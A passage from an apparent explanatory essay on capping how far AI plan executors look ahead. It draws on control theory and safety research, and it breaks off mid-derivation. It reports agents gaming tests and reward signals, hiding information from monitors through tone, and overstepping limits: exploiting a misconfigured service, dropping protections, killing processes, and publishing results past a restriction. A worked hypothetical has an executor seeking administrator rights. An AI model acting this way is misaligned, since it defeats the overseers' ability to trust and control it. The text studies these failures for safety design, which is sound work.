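Camera Dropbox provides more direct evidence about search than the experiments with language models do. In the version with varying horizons, the agent plans with a complete model of the game instead of learning by trial and error. It calculates which action gives the highest total over a fixed number of steps and takes it. A receding-horizon controller with the same model and scoring would make the same choices. The scoring differs slightly from the usual kind because the agent adds approval at every step, not just the last. Still, the experiment shows that a longer lookahead at run time can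 lead a planner to disable a sensor, though the grid had only 16 squares.

### Finding a long route by accident

Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that a shorter horizon is always safer. In a section headed "No Guarantees", they describe a three-step task in which the agent chooses only once, between an upper and a lower path. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and earns −91.

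Rewards like these would produce that result:

| Path | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

The upper path leads by 1 to −1 after one step, but the lower path leads by 9 to −9 after two. An agent that looks all three steps ahead chooses the upper path. An agent that looks one step ahead makes the same choice and earns as much, but only by luck.

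Reward hacks can arise in the same way. If the first steps of a long hack happen to earn a good reward within the horizon, an agent may take them for that reason and then find the rest of the hack within reach. Farquhar and colleagues therefore can't prove that a short horizon excludes hacks above a certain length. They argue that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one deliberately. Hacks that look good over a long period but are actually harmful are hard to find, so they think a short-sighted agent is very unlikely to stumble on one.

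Lindner told Filan that another reason for optimism is that preparations for a hack usually look strange to an overseer. For example, pushing a box in front of a camera has no obvious purpose in a task about putting a box in a hole. An overseer can decline to reward such a step without understanding what it is for. But Lindner accepted that steps an overseer approves for their own sake could turn out to prepare for a hack.

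The reply seems sound for Camera Dropbox but less so for repairs to computer systems, where the first steps towards excessive access may be ordinary. Suppose the route to administrator rights begins with looking up who manages the storage and opening a support request. An executor that only needs more space might take the same two steps. It would then have to choose only three more correct steps at random, instead of five, before the end of the route came within its lookahead. With ten actions per step, the chance of doing so rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. An executor that chose at random could be expected to get there eventually if it repaired thousands of plans.

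As the example with two paths suggests, lowering the cap on lookahead from three steps to two will usually make a harmful repair harder to find, but it could also keep the executor from seeing a bad result at the third step. A designer should therefore test an executor at the exact cap it will use.

### The performance cost

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will achieve less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, because it does not optimise for total reward. That did no harm in their programming experiment, where the reward was faulty and the model that earned less of it wrote better programs. Where the reward is accurate, a short horizon may make the system worse.

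They give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move at first looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty producing it, because an overseer would not have seen its value.

Filan was less sure about this example, because the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested that opening moves by Go programs illustrate the problem better. Some look bad until a player works through the next ten moves or so, a small part of a game that typically lasts about 200. If other tasks are like this, a lookahead of ten might recover much of what a lookahead of three loses. But it would also be long enough to find the eight-step route to administrator rights.

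Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) view short horizons in training more favourably than limits at run time in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. They expect that limiting how much a system optimises at run time would significantly reduce its performance, and that the benefit would not justify the loss. They think training with a short horizon avoids optimisation over long periods without hindering performance over shorter ones. Several of these researchers also developed MONA, so their endorsement of the method is not independent.

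Their doubts about run-time limits also apply to a lookahead cap, but probably less strongly than to a cap on a whole AI system. The lookahead cap doesn't limit the planner, and it limits the executor only when a step fails, so most of its drawbacks would come from failures that have no short repair.

Some of those failures will have long but harmless repairs. Suppose that compression frees too little space and the storage owner is away. The executor might still finish by reserving space on another server the company has approved for this use, copying the batch there, checking the copy and updating the index of records. If only the fourth step improves the score, an executor capped at three steps will miss this repair for the same reason it misses the route to administrator rights. Someone then has to deal with the failure by hand or approve a new plan.

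## How foresight returns through the score at the end of the horizon

A lookahead cap limits how many steps the executor predicts, but the end-of-horizon score can carry information about everything that comes later. If the score reflects the distant future accurately, an executor that looks one step ahead will choose as well as one that plans without limit. This follows from Richard Bellman's equation for problems where each choice affects later ones.

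### Why one step can be enough

Let V*(s) be the lowest possible cost of finishing the task from state s, over all sequences of actions of any length. Every such sequence begins with some action a, which costs c(s, a) and leads to a next state, s′. The cheapest way to finish from there costs V*(s′), by definition. So the cheapest sequence that begins with a costs c(s, a) + V*(s′), and the best choice of a gives Bellman's equation:

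V*(s) = the lowest value, over all actions a, of c(s, a) + V*(s′)

A receding-horizon controller can look ahead just one step and use V* as its end-of-horizon score. It then chooses the action with the lowest c(s, a) + V*(s′), which is the first action of an optimal complete plan. It plans again from s′ and, for the same reason, takes the next action of an optimal plan. By the end, its total of c over all steps is V*(s), which no amount of lookahead could have lowered. If actions have uncertain results, the same argument holds for the average total.

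With this score, raising the cap from one step to three or 20 would slow the executor's calculations without improving its choices.

### The migration with a longer-range score

Suppose that compressing files can fix the failure at step 7 but will not work again. Each later failure will require asking the owner for space, which takes two steps, unless the executor has acquired administrator rights. Acquiring them takes eight steps and prevents all further failures. The disk will fill up four times in this migration, including the failure at step 7, and six more times in later migrations.

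The table gives totals in steps and leaves out the approved steps, which are the same in every case. Each total is one step now plus the fewest steps needed to deal with the failures that remain.

| First step of the repair | Score covers this migration only | Score covers later migrations too |
|---|---|---|
| Compress files | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Ask the owner for space | 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
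| Begin the route to administrator rights | 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 + 7 = 8 |

In both columns the executor looks one step ahead. When the score covers only this migration, it compresses files and expects to ask for space three times. When the score also covers later migrations, compressing only delays the best-scoring solution, which is to acquire the rights, so the executor starts on the route to them at once. The comparison at the next step is much the same, because continuing takes seven more steps and compressing first would make that eight. The executor completes the route by making seven more one-step choices.

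This can happen even if the score is imperfect. The route leads by one step, so the executor still chooses it as long as each score is off by less than half a step.

The score can favor administrator rights even if no one writes that preference into it. Suppose the designers estimate the score from records of past migrations, by averaging how much work remained from each situation. If executors with broad access usually finished sooner, situations on the way to broad access will tend to score well too, because the successful runs passed through them. A hand-written bonus for holding the rights would draw the executor toward them less effectively, because with a three-step cap the bonus would affect its plans only once the rights were within three steps.

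A score can cover a long period without leading to the rights, though, if it assumes cautious behaviour later. Suppose the score is the predicted number of steps that a person who always asks the owner would need to deal with the remaining failures. Over all ten failures, the total is 19 steps if the executor starts by compressing, 20 if it starts by asking, and 21 if it starts the route. The first step of the route gains nothing, because the person in the prediction never finishes the route.

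### Ideal approval and an objection

Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar result for MONA, their short-horizon training method, in which an overseer's approval replaces the score. They call approval ideal when it equals the average total reward that a perfect policy would earn from the next state onwards. An agent that maximises its immediate reward plus ideal approval behaves optimally over the whole task. The proof is Bellman's argument with rewards in place of costs.

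The theorem shows that short-sighted training can in principle match the best possible performance, as measured by the task's own reward. The paper presents this as good news, but in Camera Dropbox the best policy by that measure blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes, so ideal approval would have taught the agent to tamper. The experiment avoided this by basing approval on an agent that played as intended.

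A second theorem covers approval of that kind. If approval reflects what a particular expert would earn by carrying on from the next state, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a one-step improvement on the expert, whereas imitation would not improve on the expert at all. The score that assumes a person who always asks works the same way.

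They also cite Ngo (2020), who questions the value of short-sighted training. The objection has a precise form. Let M(s, a) be the approval that an overseer gives to action a in state s, and define a new reward, R:

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next state)

Here γ is the discount rate. Rearranging this equation gives Bellman's equation for an agent that maximises the long-run total of R, with M as the long-run value of each action. That agent therefore prefers the same actions as one that maximises only its immediate approval. So whatever approval an overseer gives, some ordinary, long-horizon training would have the same ideal result, and the short horizon alone does not make that result safe. An agent might learn to work out distant consequences to predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve.

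The objection also has a practical side. To train a capable executor, an overseer must be able to tell whether a request for access will help at step 15, and scoring requests on that judgment puts back the foresight that the short horizon removed. Judging actions in advance is also harder than waiting to see how they turn out, so on this view short-sighted training creates a lot of extra work for little gain in safety.

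Farquhar and colleagues reply that this foresight "makes sense to the overseer". An agent gets no extra approval for a strategy whose benefits the overseer can't see, and such strategies usually have drawbacks. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, while a scanner checks all outgoing code. Ordinary training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. An agent trained with MONA would have no reason to learn this, because compressed code would look no better to the overseer, even one who had never thought of compression as a danger.

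The reply seems right about strategies that nobody foresees. The formula for R starts from approval that someone has already given, whereas in practice designers choose between measuring results and asking for a judgement. These methods differ most when a strategy works for reasons that no overseer understands. But an overseer who cares only about fast migrations can see why administrator rights would help, and would approve each step towards them. The overseer's understanding protects against this repair only if the overseer also objects to it.

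### Where the score gets its information

The reply also assumes that approval comes from someone's judgement and not from results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption in a loan experiment. A language model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised the model for mentioning nationality in the rewritten text.

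When another language model judged the rewritten text, an agent trained with MONA made decisions that did not depend on nationality. The researchers then had a separate model, which was no longer learning, read the rewritten application and make the loan decision, and they based the agent's approval on how good that decision was. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the second model's decisions followed the tone. The horizon was as short as before, so the agent had no incentive to prepare anything for its own later step, but it did have an incentive to influence the model that finished the task.

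A designer could make the same mistake with a lookahead cap by simulating the rest of the migration to calculate the end-of-horizon score. The executor's own search would stop after three steps, but its choice would depend on predicted results at step 20. A cap should therefore count the steps that any program predicts to produce the score, as well as those in the executor's search.

Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

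| Source of approval | What it can reward |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Only actions that would help the overseer's own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Actions whose benefits the overseer can see |
| The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor expects to score well |
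| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and scores the result | Hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the real task and the overseer uses the final reward | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

They expect the second source to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main language model experiments. The first source is safer but more restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan.

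The third is riskier than it looks, because it can reward a hack even if nobody involved wants one. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signs of nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, but the overseer would see only the forecast. In a market on when migrations will finish, traders could forecast an earlier finish as soon as an executor began to acquire administrator rights, and an overseer who trusted the market would then reward that step.

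### A long-range score that follows the plan

Engineers often want a score that reflects the distant future, because an executor with a short horizon can otherwise perform badly. In *Magellan* (2024), an MIT doctoral thesis, Reeves argues that existing plan executors focus on a short period and represent what comes after it only weakly, which makes their behaviour inefficient and brittle on long missions.

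Magellan directs several mobile agents, such as robots. It plans exact movements over a limited horizon, then plans again as the mission proceeds. Its end-of-horizon score, which Reeves calls a heuristic, accounts for the constraints and objectives of the entire activity plan. Magellan can therefore choose a robot's next movement to suit a much later appointment without calculating every movement in between. Reeves reports solutions ten times better than those of the best earlier methods on problems with several agents.

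Magellan also uses the heuristic to check continuously whether the rest of the plan is still possible. If a constraint can no longer hold, Magellan reports the cause to the activity planner, which makes a new plan. An executor with a lookahead cap is supposed to hand back problems in much the same way, and a score like this would let it do so before reaching the step that would fail.

The information in Magellan's heuristic comes from an existing plan. A migration executor could use a similar score that gave credit for completing approved steps on time and none for access that the plan did not mention. The executor would then have long-range guidance towards the approved result but no reason to prepare for later migrations. However, administrator rights might be the quickest way to complete the approved steps. If the owner was away for a week, for example, a score based only on time and approved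 steps would favour acquiring them. The score would have to penalise acquiring the rights, or a separate rule would have to forbid it.

### Policies with no search to cap

A neural network can learn to choose good actions directly. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) reported a network that played chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. "Amortized" here means that most of the planning takes place during training, leaving little to do at each move.

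The training of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero shows how this can happen. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela normally combines a network with a search program. It plays games against itself, and the network learns to predict how much attention the search gave to each possible move. The network can then choose moves without search. Playing this way on Lichess, it reached ratings of about 2,100 to 2,300, depending on the time allowed, the level of a strong club player or better. A cap on search would not have affected its play.

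The network may still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied Leela's network on puzzles with one clearly best line of play. The network represents each of the 64 squares separately, so the researchers could replace its representation of one square with the one from a slightly different position. This had an unusually large effect when the square was the destination of a later move in the best line. The researchers could also predict the third move of that line, the player's next move after the opponent's reply, from the network's internal activity before the first move.

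Sandmann and colleagues found the same signs of look-ahead in puzzles that the network got wrong. They collected 8,648 positions where an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was different. The last layers had shifted towards safer play, away from sacrifices and attacks. When the researchers counteracted this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles, although its earlier play had given no sign that it could. An executor's record of modest repairs is therefore weak evidence that it cannot look further ahead.

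### Looking ahead inside a language model

Research on planning inside language models often uses rhymes. To finish a rhyming couplet, a model could choose the last word early and write the line to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count this as planning only if an internal representation of the future word causes the model both to write that word and to write text that leads up to it. They cite earlier research that found such planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" before writing a line that led to it. Researchers could change the line by changing this representation.

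Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in open models of the Qwen-3 family, with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On short tasks, planning improved with size. The largest model usually chose "an" over "a" when the next word would be "accountant", because of that upcoming word. In couplets, the larger models often carried the rhyme forward but did little to fit the rest of the line to it, and planning several words ahead was rare. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completed a rhyming task by improvising, whereas Claude had planned.

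Size is not the only factor in whether a model plans ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They could read information about the coming rhyme from the internal state of the largest model in each family at the end of a couplet's first line. To find out whether the models used this information, they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of cases. The other models, including the one with 70 billion parameters, almost never did.

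*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon also depends on the task, and that models keep some information about unused correct continuations. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on models to plan, because a model then has to deal with the results of its own earlier choices. Many executors will have had such training, so the short horizons in these studies may not apply to them.

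Even if they do, those horizons are measured in words, and a language model can write thousands of words of reasoning within one step of a repair. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this reasoning can add. One of its tasks asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Models that answered immediately did little better than chance. When a model wrote out its count, it could reach the answer one intermediate result at a time, but the researchers could not reliably read the final answer from its internal state until it had counted the last digit. The Qwen3 models in the study typically wrote over 10,000 characters per problem.

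An executor can plan a repair in the same way. Before it asks for access at step 7, it might write that the request will probably succeed, that the same access will help at steps 11 and 15, and that self-renewing access would also save time in later migrations. It then sends one message. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so all of this reasoning falls within one step, and a program that counts actions would record a lookahead of one.

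If models have to write out their long plans, a monitor can read them, which is some reassurance. But the model in the loan experiment conveyed information through its tone without stating it. Xu and colleagues also found that on easier tasks, a model's early internal states can contain a rough idea of the answer before it has written any reasoning. An executor trained to request broad access may need only a rough idea of this kind. Limiting the length of the reasoning would not help much either, because a long-range plan can be as short as "get administrator rights first, it will save time later."

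## Harmful repairs within a short lookahead

Suppose a designer has kept all of this long-range information out, so that the end-of-horizon score gives no credit for access and the executor cannot see more than three steps ahead. The executor could still choose a harmful repair, either because the whole repair fits within three steps or because the harm comes at the fourth step, which it cannot see.

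### How much one step can do

A cap counts steps, so it restricts an executor only as tightly as the designer restricts what one step can do. If one step may be a script, the executor can put all eight commands that lead to administrator rights into a single script and predict its result. It can also buy a year's worth of storage in one step, or ask another AI agent to solve the storage problem. That agent might take hundreds of steps, and unless it has a cap of its own, nothing limits how far ahead it looks.

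Trying every possible script would be as slow as trying every eight-step sequence, but a language model can write a plausible script without trying the others.

Farquhar and colleagues advise that a step should be "safely smaller" than one in which the system could do unacceptable harm. Their training method, MONA, does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In their programming task, a model could write code that returns the answer each test expects. They think one-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent, but only if designers shrink the steps until they can evaluate each one accurately. A weak system might safely take quite long steps, but they warn that the limit on step size could be severe for a system far more capable than humans, and they do not know how small its steps would have to be.

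In the migration, a designer could follow this advice by permitting only single commands and forbidding purchases and delegation. Any command that changes permissions, however short, would still need separate approval. Smaller steps also make harmless repairs longer. If asking the owner for space takes five small steps instead of two, a cap of three excludes it, and raising the cap to five may allow some harmful repairs again.

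Small steps also let the executor observe the situation more often. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents whose permissions changed partway through a task. Without a signal of the change, all five models usually finished the task through an action they were no longer authorized to take. When the agents were notified, three of the models did this at most once. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* attributes most of the remaining failures of a fourth model, Qwen, to bundling. In 12 of 15 cases, Qwen had issued the final action together with the preparations for it, before a notice could arrive.

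### Blocked agents that take a short, improper route

The rule that an executor must stop when it finds no repair within its cap depends on what counts as a repair. If anything that makes the failed step succeed counts, an executor that finds an improper shortcut within the cap has found a repair, and the rule does not require it to stop.

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, published in September 2024, describes an early example. OpenAI had given o1-preview, one of its first reasoning models, an exercise in which it had to hack into a target computer and retrieve a piece of text. The target never started because of a bug. While looking for the cause of the connection failure, the model found a management service left accessible by mistake. It briefly tried to fix the target, then used the service to get the text without doing the exercise.

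OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from its models, and its security did not depend on the misconfigured part. But it also saw elements of power-seeking, because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. Only two of the five stages in OpenAI's summary of the episode came after the model found the service. The earlier stages were ordinary diagnosis, which the model had reasons to do without knowing where it led, so a three-step cap would probably not have prevented the shortcut. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) for the full o1 model, published that December, reported that the company had not observed this kind of reward hacking again on its cybersecurity tasks.

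One incident doesn't show how often agents do this. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the rate in *ImpossibleBench*, using programming tasks from two standard collections, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. They made the tests contradict the written specification, either by changing the expected answer in a single test or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. They instructed the agent to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, so it could pass only by cheating.

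GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer. On those with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, and o3 49%. Models cheated much less on LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve writing one function instead of changing a large program. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of those with one altered answer. All of these models have since been superseded, so the rates are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is now.

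Many of the cheats were short. Claude models mostly edited the tests, which can take a single step and succeeds at once, so a lookahead cap would do little against it. Some other changes helped. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for human attention and end the run, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from cheating in other ways. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

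The flag's effect is encouraging for the proposal, which also relies on the executor handing problems back. It suggests that the executor should be able to do this at any time, even when it has found a repair that appears to work.

A broken tool can also lead an agent to drop a safeguard. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models tasks that involved editing files, uploading them or querying a database. Each task required some protection, such as making a backup before an edit or scanning a file before an upload. When the researchers made the protective service fail, the agent lost the protection in 41 of 249 runs. The number was lower when faults were placed at random (9 of 247 runs), partly because fewer of those runs encountered a fault. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still finished the task, so a reviewer who checked only for task completion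 would have missed the problem.

Skipping a failed check is often the shortest repair. It removes one step from the approved plan and adds none, so its plan distance is 1. Replacing the broken scanner with another has a distance of 2. Limits on both lookahead and plan distance therefore leave the worse repair available, and an executor that prefers the smallest change will choose it.

The seven models behaved differently. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with a targeted fault. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it had usually worked without one from the start (in 25 of 36 runs). Even with no faults, agents left out a required protection in about a third of runs. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues found that repeated failures made DeepSeek V4 Pro more likely to go on without protection. It did so in 7 of 36 runs when the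 service could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern.

Agents also overstep when nothing is broken. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Every task had an authorised way to finish, but agents still took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models. Longer reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% against 19.3%). Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% of the runs where they didn't, although this comparison doesn't establish that consulting was the cause.

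Reasoning effort is not the same as lookahead, but the result fits the more general point that an executor can predict an action's effects perfectly and still lack permission to take it. For this reason, *DelegationBench* (2026), which measures when agents should ask before acting, treats lack of permission as a separate reason to ask, which can apply even when the agent knows every relevant fact.

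More persistent models may make these problems worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes internal use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was told to post some results only on an internal channel, but it followed a public benchmark's conflicting instructions and published the results. It spent an hour finding a way past the restriction that should have prevented this, so the case is a poor example of a short repair.

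A better example comes from tests OpenAI ran after pausing access and adding safeguards. The model found that stuck processes were making every command hang. It responded with one command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI lists this among the actions its new monitoring missed, all of which it judged to be of low severity. The repair is one step long, so even the lowest possible cap on lookahead would allow it.

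### A car that sees the obstacle too late

The executor's lookahead can also be too short to reveal the harm. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can slow by 5 m/s each second. It needs four seconds to stop, at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it covers 40 m. A stationary obstacle lies ahead. The car's controller predicts one second ahead, replans every second, and keeps its speed unless it predicts a collision.

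At 20 m/s, one second of prediction covers 20 m, so the obstacle first appears in the controller's predictions when it is 20 m away. The car brakes as hard as it can but has only half the distance it needs. Its speed at the obstacle is

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 20) = √200 ≈ 14 m/s

A longer lookahead would help, but not reliably. With two seconds of prediction, the controller detects the obstacle at 40 m, just in time for an emergency stop. But it only has to avoid a collision within those two seconds, and it can do that by slowing the car gently. If the car slows by 1 m/s each second, its predicted position after two seconds is 2 m short of the obstacle, and it is still travelling at 18 m/s. After the first second of this plan, the car can no longer stop in time.

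The one-second controller makes the same mistake when it begins to brake. It predicts that after one second of hard braking it will be 2.5 m from the obstacle and moving at 15 m/s. There is no crash within its lookahead, but every possible continuation ends in one.

### Ending every plan in a safe state

Control engineers solve this problem by restricting where a plan may end. The controller can use a short lookahead, but must reject any plan that does not end in a state from which a safe continuation exists. For the car, with speed v and distance d to the obstacle, these are the states in which it can still stop:

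v² ÷ (2 × 5) ≤ d

The left side is the distance the car needs to stop. The set of acceptable final states is called the terminal set. The table compares two controllers that both predict one second ahead, with the car starting 60 m from the obstacle.

| Time | No rule about the final state | Must be able to stop from the final state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m away at 20 m/s | 60 m away at 20 m/s |
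| 1 s | 40 m away at 20 m/s | 40 m away at 20 m/s |
| 2 s | 20 m away at 20 m/s | 22.5 m away at 15 m/s |
| 3 s | 2.5 m away at 15 m/s | 10 m away at 10 m/s |
| 4 s | Has crashed at about 14 m/s | 2.5 m away at 5 m/s |
| 5 s | | Stopped at the obstacle |

After one second, the controller with the rule checks a plan to keep its speed. The plan would leave it 20 m from the obstacle when it needs 40 m to stop, so the controller rejects it and brakes, without having to predict the crash.

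The rule also works for longer plans if every state in the terminal set has a backup action that breaks no constraint and leads to a state in the set. For the car, the backup action is to brake fully, or to stay put once it has stopped. Suppose the controller finds a permitted plan with actions a₁ to aₙ, which ends in the terminal set. After carrying out a₁, it has to plan again. It can reuse a₂ to aₙ and add the backup action at the end. This new plan also has n actions, breaks no constraint and ends in the terminal set, so the controller always has a permitted plan, even if it finds nothing better.

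The same argument applies after every later action, so a controller that starts with a permitted plan will always have one. Control theorists call this guarantee recursive feasibility.

The guarantee holds only if the model's predictions are right. If the road is wet and the car can slow by only 4 m/s each second, it needs 50 m to stop, and a controller designed for 40 m will brake too late. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the weakest braking they consider plausible, but the car must then drive more slowly. The sensors must also detect the obstacle in time. If they reached only 20 m, the car would have to stay below about 14 m/s to be able to stop within that distance.

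### Safe states for a software executor

An executor in the migration could follow a similar rule. Suppose the full storage also contains old snapshots of the company's records, and deleting them would make room for the batch in one step. At step 15, the approved plan compares the new records with the old ones. This time the comparison shows that some records had been damaged before the migration began, and the only good copies were in the snapshots.

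An executor that looks three steps ahead from step 7 would not foresee this, but it could reject the deletion if every repair had to leave all earlier versions of the records recoverable. A fuller terminal set for this migration might also require one of the two servers to be able to answer requests and the executor to hold no permissions beyond those in the approved plan. The backup action would be to stop and call a person.

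Ma and colleagues tested a narrower kind of condition, which a separate program checked just before each sensitive action took effect. For example, the program let an agent modify a file only if an identical copy of the original existed. The researchers observed no loss of protection in 576 scheduled runs with these checks, compared with 97 losses in 288 runs without them. They note that a correctly built check should give this result by design, so the result is not evidence that the conditions cover everything that matters. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks if the checks only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if it also received guidance on safe alternatives.

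Such conditions are practical when designers know exactly what they want to protect. A complete terminal set is much harder to specify for software than for the car in the example, whose relevant state is two numbers. The state of a migration includes other teams' programs, scheduled jobs and messages that people have already acted on, and the executor may be able to observe very little of it. A snapshot may look unused because the one program that needs it runs once a year.

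Stopping may not be safe either. A parked car can usually stay where it is, but the problems caused by a half-finished server migration can get worse over time. Staff may keep editing records on the old server, so the copies on the new one go out of date. If the executor stops after switching off the old server and before starting the new one, nobody can use the records. The terminal set would have to exclude that state, so the executor could begin the switch only if its lookahead covered all of it. Some approved plans may therefore need a higher lookahead cap to be safe.

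Some actions also cannot be undone by any backup action. When OpenAI's long-horizon model published its results, the company quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own work. That did no obvious damage, but a repair that exposed customers' records for a minute could do a lot, and no later repair would make the records private again.

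The designer should require that the executor can always stop safely and that a person can take over, which does not depend on the executor keeping any access. If the rule instead required that the executor always be able to finish the migration, a rule meant to prevent harm would give it a reason to acquire power. Administrator rights, for example, would help it satisfy the rule because they would let it finish from many situations in which it would otherwise be stuck.

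### Unlikely outcomes and dead ends

A dead end is a state from which the executor cannot reach the goal. Even with a long lookahead, an executor can run into a dead end if it predicts only some of an action's possible results.

FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) is a well-known planner with this weakness. It handles problems where actions have uncertain results by treating those results as certain. Its original version considers only the most likely result of each action. It makes a complete plan to the goal, follows it until something unexpected happens, and plans again from there. This simple method won an international competition for planning under uncertainty in 2004, to general surprise.

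The planner did well when mistakes were easy to correct. In one set of problems, a robot stacking blocks sometimes drops one, and the planner has it pick the block up again. The planner did badly on problems where an unlikely result was a dead end, because it left that result out of its planning. A later version can plan on any possible result, but it plans as if it could choose which one occurs, so its plans tend to rely on lucky results. Both versions failed most of their attempts at the problems with dead ends in the 2004 competition.

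*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) gives the example of a climber stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely result predicts a safe descent, so it chooses to climb down at once, and replanning cannot recover from a fatal fall.

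The evidence from competitions is less one-sided than this example. On one type of problem with dead ends from the 2004 competition, the later version of FF-Replan was the only planner that ever succeeded, even though some of the others took account of probabilities. Yoon and colleagues also ran it on the problems from the 2006 competition, where it did best on three of the five types with dead ends and came a close second on the other two. They attribute this partly to its speed on large problems, partly to easier problems, and partly to luck, since it seems to have avoided flat tyres by chance in a driving task.

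FF-Replan plans all the way to the goal, so a higher cap on lookahead would not fix this weakness. Suppose that, in the migration, restarting the storage system clears enough temporary files for the batch but has a 2% chance of corrupting the records. An executor that predicts only the usual result expects the restart to work in one step, so it prefers this to asking the owner, which takes two steps. The possible harm is only one step away, within the executor's lookahead, but the executor never examines the branch where it occurs.

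A rule about safe final states can exclude this repair only if it applies to every possible result of the action. But a strict version of that rule would exclude nearly every action, since almost any command on a live system has a tiny chance of doing permanent damage. The designer must therefore choose a probability below which the executor may ignore an outcome, and then estimate the probabilities of failures that may never have happened on that system.

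## How a chain of short repairs can follow a long-range plan

A lookahead cap and a rule about safe final states both apply to one repair at a time. An executor could obey both at every repair and still leave the company with a result that nobody would have approved. In the migration, for example, the executor requested access at steps 7, 11 and 15. It never looked more than three steps ahead, but together the requests added up to a request for much broader access.

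If several repairs in a row favour access, that could be a coincidence. Coincidence is less likely if something that lasts from one repair to the next favours access every time. This might be a score that every repair uses, a memory that every repair reads and updates, or a process that keeps some executors and discards others. A walker in fog who can see only three metres ahead can still cross a county with a compass. In the same way, the chain would follow a long-range course even though the cap limited each repair as designed.

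### A score that every repair uses

By Bellman's argument, an executor with a perfect end-of-horizon score needs only one step of lookahead to act optimally. Removing information about the distant future from that score does not necessarily remove the danger, because on some tasks a controller with a short lookahead and no end-of-horizon score does nearly as well as one with unlimited lookahead.

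Grüne and Rantzer (2006), in *Suboptimality estimates for receding horizon controllers*, showed how to calculate what a short lookahead costs over a whole task, and *On the Infinite Horizon Performance of Receding Horizon Controllers* (2008) contains the journal version. The core of the argument is short. Let W(s) be the lowest total cost that the controller predicts over its next n steps from state s. The controller takes an action a, which costs c(s, a) and leads to state s′. Suppose that at every state on its way,

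W(s) − W(s′) ≥ α × c(s, a)

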